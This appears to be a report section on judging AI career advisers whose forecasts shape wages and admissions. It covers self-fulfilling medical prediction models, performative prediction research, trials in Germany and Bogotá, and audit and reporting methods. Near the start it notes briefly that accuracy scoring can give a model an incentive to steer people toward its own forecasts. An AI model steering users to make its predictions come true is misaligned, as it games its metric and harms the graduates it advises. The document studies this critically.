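Developers usually judge a forecaster by how often its forecasts come true. This can mislead them about a career adviser, because advice can bring about the outcome it predicts or prevent it. The wage examples from earlier sections include every combination of right and wrong forecasts with good and bad results. "Better off" and "worse off" compare graduates with what they would have earned without the forecast:

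| | Graduates are better off | Graduates are worse off |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast comes true | People expect an occupation to decline, but the adviser forecasts $80,000. Enough of them train, employers stay, and graduates earn $80,000. | The adviser forecasts $60,000 for a stable occupation that pays $80,000. People stay away, employers leave, and graduates earn $60,000. |
| The forecast doesn't come true | The adviser warns that a glut will cut pay to $70,000. Some people choose other work, and graduates earn $80,000 instead of $68,000. | The adviser forecasts that today's $90,000 will last. This attracts extra people, and graduates earn $68,000 instead of $72,000. |

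A developer who looked only at accuracy would keep the harmful adviser, whose forecast drove employers away but was exactly right, and drop the helpful one, whose warning prevented a glut but missed by $10,000. Accuracy scores may also give a model an incentive to steer people.

Whether the glut warning did good also depends on whose interests you count. Graduates earned more, but employers lost a supply of cheap labor, and about 1,500 people a year stayed out of an occupation that would have paid them well. Nobody could fill in the table from forecasts and outcomes alone, because they would also need to know what would have happened without the advice.

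### Accurate medical models that do harm

Doctors face the same problem when they use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and treats only the patients with the best forecasts. These patients have slow-growing tumors, but radiotherapy works better on fast-growing ones, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients radiotherapy would have helped.

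The usual check wouldn't reveal the mistake. Researchers often measure a model's *discrimination*, meaning how well it separates people who will have an outcome from people who won't. A common measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who dies, with ties counting as half. With invented numbers for 100 patients of each type, the result might be:

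| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing tumors | Survivors, fast-growing tumors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Treat only patients with good forecasts | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die, and the model looks better because the gap between the groups has widened. In simulations with ordinary treatment effects, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

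The same improvement in accuracy could also occur because patients benefited. If the hospital had treated nobody before, and then began treating patients who were forecast to do well, the gap would widen because those patients were living longer. An evaluator therefore has to know what people did before they had the model in order to interpret a change in accuracy.

A college could repeat the hospital's mistake by reserving tutoring for students an AI adviser predicts will pass. If it tutored the students with the worst forecasts, more of them might pass, which would lower the adviser's accuracy. In a preprint of the study, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2023) call this case "beneficial self-defeating" and warn that the drop in accuracy could lead someone to withdraw a useful model.

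They also proved that if a model's forecasts are calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, the model hasn't improved treatment. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or they have changed treatments that make no difference. This result applies only partly to career advice. An adviser can help a student by pointing out that design graduates find jobs more often than archaeology graduates. That doesn't change the chances in either field, so both forecasts would stay calibrated.

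A harmful rule can also hide later improvements. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* considers a hospital that withholds ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, from patients with less than a 10 percent chance of survival. If the machine later improved enough to save some of them, the hospital wouldn't find out. Similarly, if an adviser steers students with weak grades away from a course, it could fail to detect that better teaching now helps such students succeed.

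### Why past data miss the adviser's influence

Developers can test an AI career adviser by hiding the last few years of data and having it predict them. But graduates in those years chose their careers without its forecasts, so the test only measures how well it predicts a job market it doesn't affect. If those graduates followed an older adviser, the data would reflect that adviser's influence instead.

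Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, calculated how large the resulting error can be. If outcomes respond to forecasts in a straight line, a model fitted to old data gains an extra squared error, once a new forecaster replaces the old one, of

(strength of the reaction)² × average (new forecast − old forecast)²

In the wage example with the higher responsiveness, each extra dollar in the forecast lowers the wage by $1.20 if everyone believes the forecast. Graduates who heard a forecast of $90,000 earned $68,000, so a model fitted to their wages predicts $68,000. If the company then publishes a forecast of $80,000, the wage will be $80,000, which is $12,000 more than the model predicts. This error is 1.2 times the $10,000 change in the forecast, and more data from the same years wouldn't reduce it.

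### Separating a forecast's effect from everything else

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that researchers often can't measure a forecast's effect by recording the forecast each person saw and studying how outcomes vary with it. Most models are *deterministic*, meaning that people with the same characteristics always get the same forecast, so nobody can tell whether the forecast or the characteristics caused the outcome.

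In the earlier example, an adviser gives well-prepared students a 75 percent chance of finishing a course, and 67.5 percent of them finish. Perhaps 60 percent would have finished anyway and the encouraging forecast added the rest, or perhaps 67.5 percent would have finished whatever they heard. Both explanations fit the data, but they imply different results if the adviser changes its forecast.

Randomly varying the forecast solves this. Suppose the adviser tells a randomly chosen half of the well-prepared students that they have a 75 percent chance of finishing, and tells the other half 65 percent. If the forecast has no effect, both groups will finish at the same rate. If raising the forecast by 10 points raises the completion rate by 3 points, 67.5 percent of the first group will finish, compared with 64.5 percent of the second.

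In simulations based on US census data, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found that even a little random variation in the forecasts was enough to estimate the forecasts' effect, but that test used 200,000 records. A study would need about 3,900 students in each group to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting a three-percentage-point difference in completion rates. Halving the difference between the two forecasts would roughly quadruple that number.

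Deliberately telling some people the wrong odds would be hard to defend. An adviser can avoid this by varying the forecast only within its range of uncertainty. If it can't distinguish a 65 percent chance from a 75 percent chance for a student, either number is a fair estimate, though giving the full range would be fairer. It could also vary the order of its suggestions or which of several equally good courses it mentions. Chatbots may already provide some useful variation, since they can answer the same question differently at different times. The company would have to keep the exact answers to use this variation in a test.

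When forecasts aren't randomized, researchers can sometimes use the form of the forecasts to measure their effect, most easily when the forecasts have labels. New York's admissions website calls a chance of 99 percent "high" and one just below it "medium", although applicants on either side of the line are nearly identical. If many more applicants list the program just above the line, the label probably caused the difference. Researchers learn the label's effect only near the line, unless they assume that the effect is the same for everyone.

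A similar approach can work when the forecasting model is more complicated than the process it predicts. Suppose that without forecasts, a student's chance of finishing would rise in a straight line with grades, but the adviser's forecasts follow a curve. If completion rates bend at the same grades as the forecasts, the forecasts must be influencing them. However, researchers would have to know that the relationship would be a straight line without forecasts, which they rarely do for careers.

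When none of these conditions held, predictions were worse with the forecast in the analysis than without it, because the analysis attributed effects of students' own characteristics to the forecast. Even when the conditions do hold, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues recommend changing forecasts in small steps instead of relying on estimates for forecasts very different from any that people have seen.

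Wisconsin's public schools are a rare case in which researchers studied a forecast's effect as well as its accuracy. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a score for each middle school student's chance of graduating on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk (*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, 2025). *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2025) found that the scores accurately sorted students by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers couldn't reliably rule out that it had no benefit. They question how much individual predictions add when inequality largely determines the outcomes.

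When people compete for places, one person's forecast can affect another person's outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume this doesn't happen, and all these methods share that limit. Randomizing individual forecasts can therefore help to estimate the follower share, but not the effect of crowding on the market.

### What researchers test now

Companies and researchers mostly check whether advice is correct. In *Domain-Grounded Evaluation of LLMs in International Student Knowledge*, Daitx and Amar (2025) asked several language models realistic questions about studying abroad and scored whether the answers were correct, complete and free of made-up information. Both work for ApplyBoard, a company that helps students apply abroad, and they offer their method as an audit for companies to run before releasing an adviser. Accuracy matters because a student can lose a place over a wrong visa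 rule, but an adviser could pass this audit and still send everyone to the same university.

Forecasting contests are also a poor test of an adviser's influence. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question in the latest contest between AI systems and people run by the forecasting platform Metaculus. That difference could easily be due to chance, whereas the gap a year earlier was about 20 points. According to Metaculus, typical questions in the spring contest were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. A bot's contest forecast hardly affects either outcome. The questions also had answers within months, while a wage forecast for a new student may take four years or more to check.

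Career advice depends more on *conditional* forecasts, such as what someone will earn if they study nursing. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but were significantly worse at conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts there expect gradual improvement. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a student who needs to know what studying nursing would change for them, because the people who choose nursing may differ from those who don't.

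Two randomized trials registered in 2026 come closer to testing what advice does. In Germany, Hertweck (2026), in *AI and Study Choice*, plans to recruit 15,000 students who will finish school in 2027. When they sign up, an app assigns them at random to three groups of 5,000. A chatbot then interviews each of them about their plans, and the help it gives afterward depends on the group:

| Group | What the chatbot provides |
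|---|---|
| Control | Answers to the student's questions |
| Treatment 1 | Answers, plus an overview of the fields the student mentioned |
| Treatment 2 | The same, plus specific programs at German universities and colleges |

The main outcomes are whether students change or sharpen their plans, how certain they feel, and how well their choices seem to match their interests. Students answer questions about these immediately after using the chatbot, and in a second survey in September 2027 they will report what they are studying. Because all three groups use the chatbot, the trial compares kinds of AI advice and has no group without it. Students can also keep using the chatbot after the first survey, which may make the groups more alike by the second.

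The German registration doesn't list any measure of effects on other applicants. The app assigns students individually, and they live all over the country, so the design doesn't compare places where many people got the advice with places where few did. Only 5,000 people receive suggestions of specific programs, so the trial is also unlikely to cause much crowding.

In Bogotá, Colombia, Christopher Neilson and Roman Zarate tested live admission chances on Atenea, the city's platform for free college places, where applicants rank up to three programs. The AEA RCT Registry's *Enabling Access to Free Higher Education in Bogotá through Personalized Admission Chances* (2026) lists a planned sample of about 32,000 applicants in June 2026, split into three groups. The first group sees the usual website. The second sees its chance of admission on each program's page. The third sees these chances too,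 and also gets a warning before submitting a risky list, along with up to three suggested programs.

The researchers will measure whether applicants change their lists, how likely their lists are to leave them without a place, and whether they get their first choice, as 11.5 percent did in an earlier round. The trial is large enough to detect a rise of 1.8 percentage points in that last figure, or about 190 more students. Such a rise could be misleading, because applicants can improve their chance of getting a "first choice" by putting a less popular program at the top. The researchers also plan to survey applicants about their true preferences, which could show whether that happened.

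Unlike those running the German trial, the Bogotá researchers plan to look for effects on others. They will track rejections, waiting lists and empty places, and compare programs by the share of their applicants who saw the new information. But they didn't set that share randomly. Two-thirds of all applicants get the information, so in a program with 300 applicants the share would usually fall between 61 and 72 percent if only chance were at work. Larger differences would probably mean that the tool itself had attracted people to some programs. The comparison may therefore miss crowding or confuse it with a program's growing popularity.

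The trial should reveal more about the follower share. Some applicants get suggestions chosen at random from programs where they have more than a 10 percent chance of admission. Everyone else who gets suggestions sees one random program among them. This lets the researchers count how often people add a program just because the website displayed it. The researchers also randomize the order of suggestions, which will show how much being listed first influences applicants. The registry doesn't list any results yet.

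### Audit how concentrated the advice is

Existing trials leave out much of what an adviser's developers need to know, but five steps, taken in order, could supply most of the missing information. The cheapest is to have the adviser make recommendations to thousands of simulated users and count how many get the same ones.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides an example to follow. The researchers wrote 900 descriptions of students, changed only labels such as "low-income" or "Asian female", and asked six language models multiple-choice questions about each student. They then measured how much each label changed the advice across 243,000 responses. When the descriptions included almost no other information, the models rated the likely careers of low-income students 0.59 points lower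 on a four-point scale than those of an unlabeled student, and the likely careers of affluent students 0.39 points higher.

The average difference between labeled and unlabeled students was 0.19 points when descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they included figures such as grades and attendance. An audit should therefore include short, vague requests as well as complete profiles, because many users won't type in their whole school record. The researchers' multiple-choice format is easy to score, but an audit should also include full conversations in which the adviser can name any course or job.

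To detect crowding, the auditor would give the simulated users the same mix of grades, locations and interests as real applicants, then count recommendations per available place. Suppose the adviser ranks a course with 100 places first for 2,000 of 50,000 simulated users. If 1 percent of those 2,000 follow the advice, the course gets 20 more applications, which is harmless, but if 20 percent do, it gets 400 more, four times its number of places.

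If each conversation costs five cents, 50,000 of them cost $2,500, and writing realistic profiles takes additional time. Outside researchers could audit a public chatbot, and a school district or education ministry could demand an audit before buying an adviser. Developers would have to repeat the audit after each major update, because Adamczyk and colleagues found that biases varied a lot between models. The audit can't show whether anyone would act on the advice.

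### Simulate the market at several follower shares

The developer can then simulate what would happen if different shares of people followed the advice. In the wage example with the higher responsiveness, compare an adviser that publishes $68,000, the wage that would follow if nobody heard a forecast, with one that publishes the equilibrium wage of $80,000. Everyone else expects today's $90,000 to last:

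| Follower share | Wage if the adviser publishes $68,000 | Wage if the adviser publishes $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $68,000 | $68,000 |
| 5% | $69,300 | $68,600 |
| 20% | $73,300 | $70,400 |
| 50% | $81,200 | $74,000 |
| 100% | $94,400 | $80,000 |

The $68,000 forecast would score perfectly in a private test. When up to half of people follow it, it also brings the wage closer to equilibrium than the other forecast does. But if everyone follows it, it causes a severe shortage. A developer who simulated only today's user numbers could therefore choose an adviser that becomes harmful as more people follow it. A sensible rule would be to approve an adviser up to a certain share of people following it, and test it again before it passes that share.

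A simple simulation like this needs almost no computing. Simulating the allocation of college places may take only a day of computing, as it did for the New York caps, if the developer has the applications and the admissions rules. An education ministry that holds these records could run the simulation itself or require one from any company that wants to use the records. A realistic model of occupations would take economists much longer to build, and its results would still depend on uncertain estimates of how strongly students and employers respond.

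Simulated worlds can also test whether an AI system can predict the effects of a change. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can return to a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. A similar test for career advisers could replay a simulated labor market with and without each forecast. But an adviser that predicts a simulated economy well may still be wrong about a real one, so the developer should publish the predictions from the simulation before the next step of testing, then compare them with what happens.

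### Run a saturation trial

A saturation trial would show whether the advice helps people overall or mainly shifts places and jobs from some people to others. In a preprint, Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a related design for medicine: randomly choosing which doctors have access to a model, then comparing their patients' outcomes. For career advice, researchers would have to randomize whole admissions or labor markets rather than individual schools, because students from different schools compete for the same places.

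The trial should include at least one market where the share of people who follow the advice is as large as the adviser might eventually reach. This is difficult if people rarely act on the advice, since even a market where everyone receives it may have few followers. Researchers could try to increase the share by sending reminders or helping with applications, but they would then be testing a more persuasive adviser than the one people normally use.

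Sending advice to more people costs little. The main difficulties are coordinating dozens of markets, waiting for results and withholding possibly useful advice from some people. Withholding advice may be impossible with a free chatbot, but the company could release a new version first in randomly chosen regions. That trial would measure only what the new version adds.

Public agencies that run central admissions or job websites are best placed to run such a trial. A ministry could also require one as a condition of giving large advisers access to detailed admissions data. A company has little reason to run one voluntarily, because an ordinary trial that ignores losses to nonusers will usually make its product look better. Even a well-run saturation trial measures only applications, places or first jobs unless someone keeps following the participants.

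### Follow entrants for years

Students who start a four-year course in 2027 on an AI adviser's guidance will graduate in 2031, and tracking their earnings for five years would extend the study to 2036. Researchers could report enrollment within months, dropout after a year and first jobs soon after graduation, but they would need the later earnings data to see whether a glut had developed.

Researchers should also follow people whom the adviser discouraged. A study that includes only entrants can't detect the harm when a gloomy forecast keeps someone out of an occupation that would have suited them. The company would have to store the forecasts each participant saw, the version of the adviser and any random choice it made. Otherwise, researchers ten years later would know what people earned but not what advice they had received.

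Linking an AI adviser's logs to tax and education data costs much less than surveying every user each year, but it requires consent or legal permission, strong privacy protection and stable funding. A national statistics office could link the data without giving the company that runs the adviser anyone's tax records. Lawmakers could require large advisers to keep these logs, and governments that fund such tools could make following up with users part of the grant.

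By 2036, the company will have replaced the adviser many times, so the results will be more useful for learning how students and wages respond to advice than for deciding whether to keep that model. They also won't establish how much of a fall in wages the adviser caused, because research budgets, recessions and new technology will have changed demand too. Keeping the randomly chosen markets separate in the analysis would help, but graduates who move between them would make the comparison less clear.

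### Report benefits beside accuracy

Each set of results should include what happened to people as well as how accurate the forecasts were. For college advice, this could mean how many applicants got a place, how much they liked it and whether they finished. For occupations, it could mean employment, earnings after training costs and whether people would choose the same career again. The results should also cover people who didn't use the adviser, because they may have lost places or jobs to those who did.

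Averages can hide large losses. An average gain of $1,000 across 1,000 users could mean that every user gained $1,000, or that 500 gained $4,000 and 500 lost $2,000. Researchers should therefore report results by family income, region and grades, along with the number of people who ended up worse off than similar people who didn't get the advice. They can estimate how many losses the advice added in a group, but usually can't tell which individuals would have done better without it.

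This reporting takes little extra work once the other studies have collected the data. Agreeing on the measures before anyone sees the results is harder, but it prevents a company from picking whichever one makes its adviser look best. Public buyers could write the measures into contracts, and regulators could require them from advisers with enough users to move a market. The measures can't settle whether a gain for one group justifies a loss for another. If an adviser raises total earnings by sending more well-prepared students into engineering while others lose their places, somebody still has to decide whether that is acceptable, and the people who lost out should have a say.
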